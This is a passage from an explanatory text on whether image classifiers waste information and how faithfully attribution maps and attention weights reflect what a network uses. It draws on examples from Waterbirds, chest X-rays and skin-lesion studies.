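| Ears and mane | 90% | 92.8% | 0.09 bits |

In the second row, using the tail improves the classifier's probabilities but not its accuracy. The classifier can give its answer a probability of 97% when the tail agrees with the ears and only 69% when it doesn't. That difference matters to someone who wants to check every doubtful photograph by hand, but a classifier that ignores the tail wastes nothing if only the number of correct answers matters.

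Testing regions one at a time can also miss wasted information. If a classifier uses only the ears, adding just the tail or just the mane doesn't raise its accuracy, but adding both raises it by 2.8 points.

How much information a feature adds to the others also depends on the collection of photographs. If every horse picture has a watermark and no mule picture does, the watermark determines the label, and the ears, tail and mane add nothing, though they would add a lot in a collection without watermarks. Anyone who claims that a classifier wastes information therefore has to specify the images as well as the measure of success.

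### Suppressors

A region can be useless alone and still valuable in combination with others. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and let s be a disturbance that is also +1 or −1, at random and independently of y. A classifier sees

x₁ = y + s and x₂ = s.

A classifier that sees only x₂ can only guess y. A classifier that sees only x₁ can identify y when x₁ is 2 or −2, but it has to guess when x₁ is 0, which happens half the time, so its accuracy is 75%. A classifier that sees both can subtract x₂ from x₁ to get y exactly. On its own, x₂ provides 0 bits of information about y, but it provides 0.5 bits when x₁ is already known. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor.

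Something similar could happen in photographs of moles. How dark a mole looks depends on both its pigment and the lighting. The healthy skin beside it shows the lighting, even if it reveals nothing about cancer, so a good classifier might compare the mole with that skin.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one example, one channel contains a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the other contains only the heartbeat. The best linear classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1, so the two channels look equally important. In another example, the channel without the signal gets twice the weight of the channel with it, although its correlation with the label is 0.04 and the other channel's is 0.83. The weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92.

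*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common methods give a suppressor. In its model, x₁ is the label plus noise, and x₂ is pure noise that correlates with the noise in x₁. If both noises have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the best possible accuracy is 84% with x₁ alone and 95% with both. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give x₂ a non-zero score when the classifier is optimal. So do two tests that measure how much the error grows when a feature is removed or shuffled.

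Wilming and colleagues count these scores as a fault. They call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label, a definition that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also uses. This makes sense for a surgeon who wants to know where in the brain a signal originates. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives another reason for the distinction: changing a suppressor may have no effect on the real-world target, just as changing the light on a mole doesn't make it benign.

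But the definition doesn't work for finding wasted information, because a classifier that ignores x₂ loses 11 points of accuracy. One of the methods that Wilming and colleagues favour, which scores each feature by its covariance with the classifier's output, even gives x₂ a higher score when the classifier ignores it. The score of x₂ is 0 for the best classifier, which uses x₂, and 0.8 for a classifier that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂.

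### Training with and without the region

Researchers can test whether a region is informative by blanking everything else in every image and training a new network on what remains. The region is informative if the network classifies new images better than chance, although the information may be redundant. A region that fails this test could still be a suppressor. As with occlusion, the outline of the blanked area must not reveal the label.

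Researchers can estimate conditional information by training some networks on complete images and others on images with the region blanked, then comparing their accuracy and log loss on new images. Each version needs several training runs. The comparison is meant to measure what the images contain, not what the original network used. One objection to remove-and-retrain, that the new network may rely on different features from the original, therefore doesn't apply here.

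Taimeskhanov and colleagues prevented a network from using the bottom strip of each photograph, and it was slightly less accurate than the same network without this restriction. Some of that loss may be due to the connections they removed rather than the missing pixels.

Comparing networks trained with and without a region has a blind spot. If training on complete images never picks up the tail, then blanking the tail costs nothing, and the region looks redundant when the network is in fact wasting it. A third test can catch some of these cases:

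1. Train a network on the region alone.
2. On fresh images, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from two numbers, the original classifier's score and the region-only network's score.
3. Fit another logistic regression on the original score alone, since rescaling a score can itself improve the probabilities.
4. Compare the two on further images.

If adding the score of a network trained only on one region improves the original classifier's predictions, the original classifier was missing useful information from that region. For a horse classifier that uses the ears and mane, adding the score of a tail-only network would raise accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. The test can't detect a suppressor, because a network trained on a suppressor alone can't predict the class better than chance.

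### Features that the final layer doesn't use

Once a network is known to be missing information, the next step is to check whether its internal features contain it. This can be done with a *probe*, a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, fitted to those features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used probes and related tests on networks that had learned shortcuts, also called spurious features.

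Their main dataset was Waterbirds, in which cut-out birds are pasted onto scenery and the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard version, 95% of the training images show the bird on matching scenery, so the background is a strong clue. They took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on several versions of the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird type and background the network handles worst. With a plain grey background, the groups differ only in the type of bird.

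| Training images | Tested with scenery | Tested with the birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Scenery matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Scenery always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the scenery always matched the bird in training, the network misclassified most images in its worst group. On a grey background, it recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained without scenery. It had therefore learned features for the birds, but the scenery outweighed them in its predictions.

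The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the link between birds and scenery from these images, yet it reached only 75.2% with scenery. A low score in the first column can therefore result from unfamiliar backgrounds as well as from a learned shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced only the final layer, fitting a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. On the standard dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training images, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue in most of those images.

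### Features that training never produced

In one case from another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, the features lacked the information. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder in the bottom half: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The label depends on the bottom half. When the top digit also matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

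Probes could still recover the label with high accuracy from the features of networks trained on 7s and 9s or on clothes, but not from those of networks trained on cars and trucks. When the digit matched in only 99% of training images, the probes worked well on all three and were almost as accurate as networks trained on the bottom half alone. A few exceptions were therefore enough for the networks to learn about cars and trucks.

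Probes were useful here because blacking out the digit gives a biased test. A 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat a black area as evidence of a 1. Even random features preserve some information about an image, so a probe can succeed without showing that the network learned anything. A probe of an untrained network provides a control for this.

Easy features can prevent a network from learning harder ones, because training changes the weights less as predictions improve. With log loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score is proportional to the predicted probability minus the correct answer. An image that a network already gets right with probability 0.99 therefore changes the weights about a fiftieth as much as one at 0.5. If an easy feature brings every training image to 0.99, further training does little to teach the network other features.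 *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified model learns a spurious feature faster than the real one if the spurious feature is simple and reliable enough by comparison.

The tests give a different pattern for each of the four causes:

| Cause of low reliance | Region-only network | Adding its score to the classifier's | Probe of the features | New final layer |
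|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Chance | No gain | Chance | No gain |
| Redundant | Better than chance | No gain | May succeed | No gain |
| Never learned | Better than chance | Gain | Fails | No gain |
| Learned but not used | Better than chance | Gain | Succeeds | Gain |

These patterns are typical of a region that is either informative on its own or not informative at all. A suppressor looks uninformative in the first two tests, so finding it requires comparing networks trained with and without the region. The probe must use images in which other regions don't reveal the label.

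### Limits of refitting the final layer

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) qualified the 2022 results in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They investigated reports that refitting the final layer helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the training set. They varied the balance of groups in both sets and found that refitting helped mainly when the new data were better balanced than the training set, with no significant gain when the balance was equal. Refitting alone therefore doesn't bring out neglected information. Using that information must also improve predictions on the new data, as it does when birds often appear on the wrong background.

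How well refitting works also depends on where the features came from. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds from random weights. Its accuracy on birds with mismatched scenery was 67.4%, and a new final layer raised it only to 73.3%. The best of the nine methods they compared reached 76.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported, because the networks differ in size, but they suggest that much of the earlier network's information about birds came from ImageNet.

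A network may also lose information between its feature maps and its final layer. Many convolutional networks average each feature map into a single number. If a map responds to a digit in the top half of the image and to a truck in the bottom half, the average mixes the two responses, and the final layer can only scale that average.

Chew and Wang measured this on images with a digit above a small photograph that determines the label. They replaced the photograph with one from another image and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with the digit. The photograph's share of the two effects was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% with a new final layer. In a network trained on images where the digit gave no clue to the label, it was 95.6%. When they replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of locations and fitted it together with the final layer, the share rose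 to 95.2%, so the feature maps did contain the information. If a new final layer doesn't help, it is worth probing earlier layers before concluding that the network never learned the relevant information.

Worst-group accuracy can also improve while a shortcut remains. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) refitted a skin-lesion classifier. In its training images, nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant case did.

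| Test images | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The refitted classifier missed far fewer cancers, but it also raised more false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. Le and colleagues found that some of the units it still used responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one. They identified these units from activation maps, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate.

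The accuracies also suggest that patches still mattered. After refitting, the classifier was more accurate with a patch than without one in both classes. Since no malignant image originally had a patch, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some for both refitting and testing. The new final layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, which would reveal the label.

### Equally accurate networks can use different regions

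Redundancy means that several good classifiers may exist for the same task, each using different regions. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed a way to describe the whole set. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

MR = (expected loss when the feature's value comes from another, randomly chosen example) ÷ (expected loss on the original data).

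An MR of 1 means no reliance, and an MR of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a chosen type whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in that set.

Suppose a horse's two ears always match, and either one identifies the animal 90% of the time. One classifier uses only the left ear and another only the right, so both have an error rate of 10%. Replacing the left ear with one from a random photograph raises the first classifier's error rate to 50%, an MR of 5. The second classifier's error rate doesn't change, so its MR is 1. Model class reliance on the left ear therefore runs from 1 to at least 5, but neither classifier is flawed, because both ears provide the same information.

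If a classifier's average loss is within ε of the lowest that any classifier could reach, making better use of the neglected regions can reduce that loss by at most ε. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real photographs, so in practice people compare against the best available classifier, which may waste the same information. This limit also applies only to average loss, so a network could be close to the best average on Waterbirds and still do badly on the few birds with mismatched backgrounds.

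Fisher and colleagues showed how to compute the range for some simpler models but left neural networks as an open problem. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents what it describes as the first method to approximate a Rashomon set for computer vision, but the method covers only one type of network.

For other networks, a rough substitute is to train many and compare them. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on clothing pictures and small colour photographs. Within a pool, they varied the starting weights, the order of the training images, the units randomly switched off during training, or all three. Networks with similar accuracy could have different attribution maps for the same image even when they predicted the same class.

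This is only indirect evidence that the networks relied on different regions, because Apicella and colleagues don't claim that the maps show what caused the predictions. Covering the same region in the images for every network in a pool would test this directly. If some networks depended on the region and others were just as accurate without it, a network's low reliance on that region would be no reason to think the network was wasting information.

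## From what a model uses to what it should use

It may be better for a network to ignore a region that helps predict the class, such as a watermark found only on the horse pictures. Whether the network should use the region depends on what people want the classifier for, which an attribution map doesn't show.

An attribution method computes its scores from a network, an image, a class and sometimes a baseline, but not from the classifier's purpose. Two hospitals that use the same network for different purposes therefore get identical maps for the same image. In pneumothorax, air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube into the chest, so a tube on an X-ray is good evidence for the diagnosis. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) shows an X-ray wrongly diagnosed with pneumothorax, for which four attribution methods all highlighted a chest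 tube.

An emergency department needs to find untreated collapsed lungs, so its classifier should rely on the lungs and not on tubes. A researcher counting past cases in an archive might accept a classifier that uses both. A perfectly faithful map would be the same for both users, so it can't justify the different recommendations.

### What could justify using a region more

Anyone who says that a classifier should use a region more is relying on some standard besides the map. Five are common.

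| Standard | What it can justify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | Using whatever improves predictions on images like the test images | Whether the improvement carries over to other images |
| Stability across settings | Preferring evidence that predicted the label in every setting tested | Whether it will do so in the next setting |
| Causal knowledge | Expecting particular evidence to fail when particular circumstances change | How much a network can learn from the evidence that remains |
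| Fairness or legal limits | Forbidding the use of some information, even if it is accurate and stable | Which of the permitted regions to use |
| Human-marked regions | Expecting useful evidence inside the marked area | Whether there is useful evidence outside it |

These standards can conflict. Using the chest tube improves accuracy on a hospital's archive, but causal knowledge gives us reason for caution. Doctors insert the tube to treat a collapsed lung, so we can expect this evidence to fail on X-rays taken before treatment, even if we have none to test. But a classifier needn't use only causes of the disease. The visible edge of a collapsed lung is an effect of the disease, and a suppressor, such as the healthy skin beside a mole, can help without being a cause or an effect.

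Better accuracy does not justify breaking fairness or legal limits. If an employer may not consider applicants' race, a classifier that screens video interviews should not use skin colour, even if doing so would help it predict the past hiring decisions in its training data. Covering the faces may not prevent this, since other parts of the video can carry the same information.

### Human-marked regions as a standard

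An expert's outline of a region is easy to compare with an attribution map, and there are good reasons to take such outlines seriously. The label on a training image records only whether a disease is present. If every pneumothorax image in the training set has a tube, training on the labels alone does not favor the lung over the tube. A radiologist's outline adds the location of the disease. Wienholt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some networks detected pneumonia partly from the small "L" and "R" markers showing the patient's left and right, and others detected COVID-19 from such markers or from the image borders. A doctor can also check a diagnosis more easily when it rests on a visible lesion than when it rests on faint texture spread across the image.

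However, a classifier can legitimately use evidence outside the outline. Wienholt and colleagues point out that congestion in the lungs often comes with an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in both lungs. If annotators outline only the cloudy areas, a classifier that sensibly uses the heart as well will seem to rely on the wrong place. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations of medical AI, therefore proposes several levels of reference region, from precise lesion outlines to indirect contextual cues.

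Networks may also solve a task differently from people. Radiologists asked to mark an enlarged heart often outline all of it, while attribution maps typically highlight only the edges that best distinguish it from a normal one. The edges are enough to show how wide the heart is, so a network that uses only them may still have all the information it needs.

Wienholt and colleagues' own network departs even further from how a radiologist works. It cuts each X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores. It therefore can't compare distant parts of the image, which a radiologist does when measuring a heart. Yet its average AUROC over ten findings was 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type. A network doesn't always need to use the regions people use, in the way people use them, to be accurate.

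### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

The best-known comparison is a study by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Ridley describes the design in *Solving the 'black box'*. The researchers used three types of convolutional network and seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. For each combination, they used an ensemble of 30 networks. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as collapsed lungs, enlarged hearts and medical devices. Three other radiologists outlined them separately as a human benchmark.

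Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the benchmark radiologists. On average, the maps' overlap with the reference outlines was 24% worse than the radiologists'. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could produce such a gap even if the networks relied on exactly the right pixels.

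Newer networks haven't closed the gap. Wienholt and colleagues used the same reference outlines to calculate hit rates, the share of cases in which the map's highest point falls inside the outline. The table compares Grad-CAM on an ordinary network with their own network's patch scores.

| Finding | Grad-CAM | Patch scores | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.972 |
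| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.510 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.195 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Average of all ten findings | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.814 |

For consolidation, the radiologists did no better than Grad-CAM, so a hit rate near 0.5 doesn't always mean the map is bad. The pneumothorax figures come from only a few cases and are very uncertain.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 520 of the same outlined findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 0.381 for a vision transformer, while the radiologists' hit rate was 0.888. The two studies averaged over different sets of findings, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

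Some of the overlap comes from diseases tending to appear in the same places. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the bright part of each map and compared it with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random or centred on the image. On a large American collection of X-rays, Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the best of these comparison boxes on only two to four of seven findings. Qiu left out an eighth finding, enlarged hearts, because a box in a fixed position met the loose criterion for overlap every time. On Saporta and colleagues' outlines, the two methods beat the comparison boxes on two or three findings, and the benchmark radiologists beat them on four to seven, depending on the scoring.

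Radiologists' outlines also vary. Saporta and colleagues gave both groups of radiologists the same instructions, but Qiu found that the benchmark group's outlines typically covered about 68% of the area of the reference outlines. A map's highest point could easily fall inside one group's outline and outside the other's.

### Whether the map or the model is at fault

When a map misses the outline, the map may misrepresent the network, the network may rely on something outside the outline, or the outline may leave out useful evidence. The overlap score is the same in all three cases.

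The first explanation doesn't apply to Wienholt and colleagues' patch network, because its output is the average of the patch scores that make up the map. The network's hit rate was still far below the radiologists', so its misses come from the network itself or the outlines.

With ordinary networks, occlusion can help check the map. If covering the outlined disease lowers the score a lot and covering the map's bright area lowers it little, the map is probably wrong. The opposite result suggests that the network relies on something outside the outline. Qiu covered each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn and recorded the change in DenseNet-121's score. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM map was only 0.20. Covering single cells misses redundant evidence, so the low correlation may be partly due to the test. Still, a Grad-CAM map that misses a lesion is poor evidence that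 such a network ignores the lesion.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combines this kind of occlusion with two tests of overlap. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests, while every medical vision-language model it tested failed at least one.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge will act on it.

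Overlap scores can reward an unfaithful map. In a thought experiment by Wienholt and colleagues, a network detects fractures only from the "R" and "L" markers. A method that highlights bones at random gets a higher overlap score than one that correctly highlights the marker, because it sometimes hits the fracture. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues more generally that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, so a metric based on it will give a lower score to a faithful map if the model works in an implausible way.

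Qiu built a real map with this problem. It multiplies the classifier's map by a second map, which shows how unusual each patch is compared with the same place on 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network trained without disease labels. By a loose criterion, the combined map matched 64% of radiologists' boxes, compared with 53% for the classifier's own map, though this gain disappeared under two other ways of turning the map into a box. The combined map also had a lower correlation with the effects of occlusion, 0.15 compared with 0.22. The second network plays no part in the diagnosis, so the better overlap is no evidence of what the classifier uses. Qiu therefore recommends the combined map for finding the disease and the original one for understanding the prediction.

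A more optimistic view is that a map's agreement with people is informative once the map is known to be faithful. *VisFIS* (2022) tested this on 4 million predictions by models that answer questions about computer-generated scenes. Predictions were more often correct when a faithful map agreed with human explanations, but agreement had essentially no relationship with accuracy when the maps were unfaithful. The result for faithful maps is still a correlation. Easy questions could lead to both correct answers and maps that agree with people, in which case getting a model to rely on the regions people chose might not make it more accurate.

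On X-rays from real hospitals, plausibility has been much less useful for catching errors. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest, then tested whether this distinguished the diseases a network had correctly reported from its false alarms, which made up between 47% and 66% of its reports. For DenseNet-121 at the hospital that supplied its training images, a correct report had a more concentrated map than a false alarm 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. The correct report had the higher network confidence 65% of the time. Adding the map measure to a confidence-based detector never raised this figure by more than about one percentage point at any of the three sites.

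Chapagai and colleagues attribute a confident false alarm to strong evidence for the disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a correct report. Their measure is also crude, since it counts a map centred on the wrong part of a lung as plausible. A measure based on the outline of the disease might do better, but a hospital using the classifier on a new patient doesn't have that outline.

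### What people infer from maps

People often argue that maps should agree with users' expectations because this increases trust, but the evidence that explanations increase trust is mixed. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation, or with a random one, found an increase.

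Their own experiment had 166 participants, each of whom saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. The researchers asked participants to rate their trust and satisfaction, and tested how well they could judge the classifier's accuracy. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the three methods. Grad-CAM helped people most to judge the classifier's accuracy. But Guided Backpropagation scored best on mathematical metrics, even though its maps barely change when the network's weights are random.

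Kares and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which a map's localization score did not indicate how well people could use the map to judge whether a prediction was correct. A map that matches the expected region may therefore be no better at helping people notice errors than one that doesn't. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study of clinicians in which showing explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

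*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausible AI explanations an ethical issue, because the aim of persuading users can conflict with the users' own aims. Increasing people's trust in a classifier by making its maps look sensible is worthwhile only if the classifier deserves the extra trust.

### Choosing the region, images and method afterwards

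Someone who looks for a neglected region after seeing the errors will usually find one. Suppose a researcher checks 20 regions for a link between a faint map and a wrong answer, when no real link exists. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of finding at least one apparent link is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The crossbar in Kumar's misread 4 is such a region, because its importance became apparent only after the mistake. To support the diagnosis, we would at least need to know how many correctly classified 4s also had faint crossbars. Looking only at the false alarms in Chapagai and colleagues' study would have been similarly misleading, because the maps for correct reports were about as concentrated on the chest.

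A few chosen images can support almost any conclusion, and selecting them at random is a simple remedy. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 randomly selected maps from a three-dimensional ResNet without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none accurately marked the core of the lesion. Qiu instead printed the examples with the highest, middle and lowest overlap, so a third of the figure showed failures.

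Trying several attribution methods gives a researcher even more freedom. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad applied nine methods to the same ResNet-50 and compared the maps with the outlines of birds in photographs. Average overlap ranged from 0.31 for a version of SHAP to 0.72 for Grad-CAM++. A researcher who chose the method after seeing the maps could therefore determine whether the network seems to neglect most of the bird.

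The methods may also address different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2025) distinguishes "Why this prediction?" from "Why this and not an alternative?" A husky's fur may help identify it as a dog but not distinguish it from a malamute, so the fur could rightly be bright on one map and dark on another. Researchers should choose the question and the method before they look at the maps, or report results from every method they tried.

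Choosing the metric afterwards causes the same problem. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used a metric similar to the insertion area. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than a random mask at 0.683. The study advises caution about this metric because it disagreed with the researchers' visual analysis, which favoured Grad-CAM's more focused maps. A second metric agreed with that analysis, so the advice has some basis. But if researchers trust a metric only when it agrees with how the maps look, they can't use it to correct a mistaken impression.

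Averaging maps over many images avoids cherry-picking but can understate the importance of an object that changes position between images. Suppose a horse appears in one of ten places, equally often, and scores 1.0 wherever it is, while a watermark in a fixed corner always scores 0.3. In the average map, each of the horse's ten places scores 0.1 and the corner scores 0.3. The watermark looks three times as important as the horse, although it scored lower in every image. Averaging over named parts, as Hinns and Martens did with "person" and "rock", avoids this problem.

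Averaging over different diseases can mislead in a similar way. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the concentration of DenseNet-121's maps distinguished correct reports from false alarms 62% of the time with all diseases combined, but the median within single diseases was only 53%. Much of the apparent signal came from which diseases the network reported there and how often it was wrong about each.

### A prediction that could fail

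A recommendation to use a region more should come with a prediction that could prove it wrong. For pneumothorax, the claim might be that a classifier would do better in an emergency department if it relied more on the lungs and less on chest tubes. Before changing the classifier, its developers should write down which X-rays they expect to improve:

| X-rays | Expected effect of the change |
|---|---|
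| Pneumothorax, no tube | Fewer missed cases |
| Tube, no pneumothorax | Fewer false alarms |
| Pneumothorax and tube | Little change, or slightly more missed cases |
| Neither | Little change |

They should also state how large an improvement would count as success. After the change, they need to use occlusion to confirm that the model's reliance moved from the tube to the lungs, since accuracy can improve for other reasons. Similar gains in all four groups would suggest a general benefit, for example from longer training.

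A control helps rule out such benefits. Suppose developers change a model to promote the lungs, and the share of cases without a tube that it misses falls from 40% to 25%. If they instead make the same kind of change to promote an equally large area around the shoulders, and the share falls to 26%, then almost none of the improvement comes from promoting the lungs specifically.

The final check should use X-rays on which the suspected shortcut fails, preferably from another hospital and from before treatment. Results from one hospital can be misleading even when researchers fix their hypotheses in advance, as Chapagai and colleagues did. After they accounted for confidence, DenseNet-121 was slightly more likely to be wrong when its maps were more concentrated, at the hospital that supplied the training images. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, so an error detector fitted at the first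 hospital did worse in Hanoi when it included the map measure.

If the prediction fails, the developers should give up the claim that using the lungs more would improve the classifier's accuracy in emergencies. They might still want it to use the lungs so that doctors can check its diagnoses, but then they would need to test whether this helps doctors catch more errors.

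## Attention modules that reweight regions

Suppose the developers of a pneumothorax classifier want it to rely more on the lungs. A common approach is to add an attention module, a small part of the network that computes a weight for each location and multiplies the features there by that weight. Developers usually train the module on the same labels as the rest of the network, without specifying which locations it should favour, so training gives high weights to locations where that lowers the classification error. If chest tubes predict the label, the module may give high weights to the locations with tubes.

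### How CBAM computes its weights

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, introduced a widely used module for convolutional networks, the Convolutional Block Attention Module. Let F be a layer's feature maps, also called channels. The module first weights whole channels, then locations:

F′ = M_c(F) ⊗ F, where M_c(F) = σ(MLP(AvgPool(F)) + MLP(MaxPool(F)))

F″ = M_s(F′) ⊗ F′, where M_s(F′) = σ(f([AvgPool(F′); MaxPool(F′)]))

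Here ⊗ means multiplication cell by cell, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

1. For the channel weights M_c, the module takes the average and the maximum of each channel over all locations. A small two-layer network (MLP) processes the averages and the maxima separately, and the module adds the results and applies σ. It then multiplies every cell of a channel by that channel's weight.
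2. For the spatial weights M_s, the module takes the average and the maximum across channels at each location, which gives two grids. A 7 × 7 filter, f, slides over these grids, and σ turns the result into one weight per location. The module multiplies all the features at a location by its weight.

Suppose a brain scan has two channels and two locations, with features (4, 2) at the tumour and (1, 6) at the skull. Channel weights of 0.9 and 0.3 turn these into (3.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 1.8). Spatial weights of 0.8 for the tumour and 0.2 for the skull then give (2.88, 0.48) and (0.18, 0.36).

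*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) places CBAM after the last convolutional layer of a tumour classifier. It describes the spatial weights as localizing tumour regions while suppressing the background and skull. But the equations contain no term for tumours or skulls, so training could also give the skull a weight of 0.8 if its shape in a slice helped to predict the tumour type.

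The survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) notes that a small receptive field may also limit the spatial weights. The filter computes each weight from a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, which covers little of the image in early layers, where the grids are fine.

A low CBAM weight also doesn't mean that the network discards a location. The weights need not add up to 1, so if every location has a weight of 0.5, the next layer can cancel the effect by doubling every value. In a ResNet, each block also adds its input to its output, and that input bypasses the module, so a location with a weight near 0 still passes on the features it had before the block.

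### How a vision transformer combines patches

A vision transformer has attention built into every layer rather than added on. *Know Your Attention Maps* (Hanna and Borth, 2025) describes the standard design, in which the network splits the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and adds a class token from which it predicts the class. A 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 196 patch tokens.

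In each layer, the network computes three vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the key vectors. This formula is a softmax, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. If the raw scores for four patches are 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

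The network adds this sum to the token's previous vector and passes the result through an MLP. Each layer has several attention heads, which do the same calculation with different queries, keys and values. An attention map usually shows the weights that the class token gives to the patches in the last layer, averaged over heads.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

The amount a location passes on depends on its features as well as its weight. A location with a weight of 0.2 and a feature value of 10 passes on 2, while one with a weight of 0.8 and a feature value of 1 passes on 0.8. On a map of the weights, the second location is four times as bright, although the first passes on two and a half times as much.

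*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes this point about transformers and proposes measuring the length (norm) of the weighted vector, ‖αv‖, instead of α. This would correct the example, but even a long vector may not affect the prediction. Two patches that pass on (3, 0) and (−3, 0) cancel out, and a patch that passes on (0, 5) has no effect if later layers use only the first number.

Deep features at a given location also carry information from elsewhere in the image, so even a correct measure of what that location contributes does not measure what the pixels at that position contribute.

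### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before vision transformers became common, language-model researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that compute a vector for each word in a text and combine the vectors using attention weights. For one film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste" and rated the review as negative, with an output of 0.01. They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

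They also compared the weights with the gradient for each word, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. They did this for two kinds of encoder, the part that computes the word vectors. One was a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each vector also contains information about surrounding words. The other was a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

| Task | τ, BiLSTM | τ, words processed separately |
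|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
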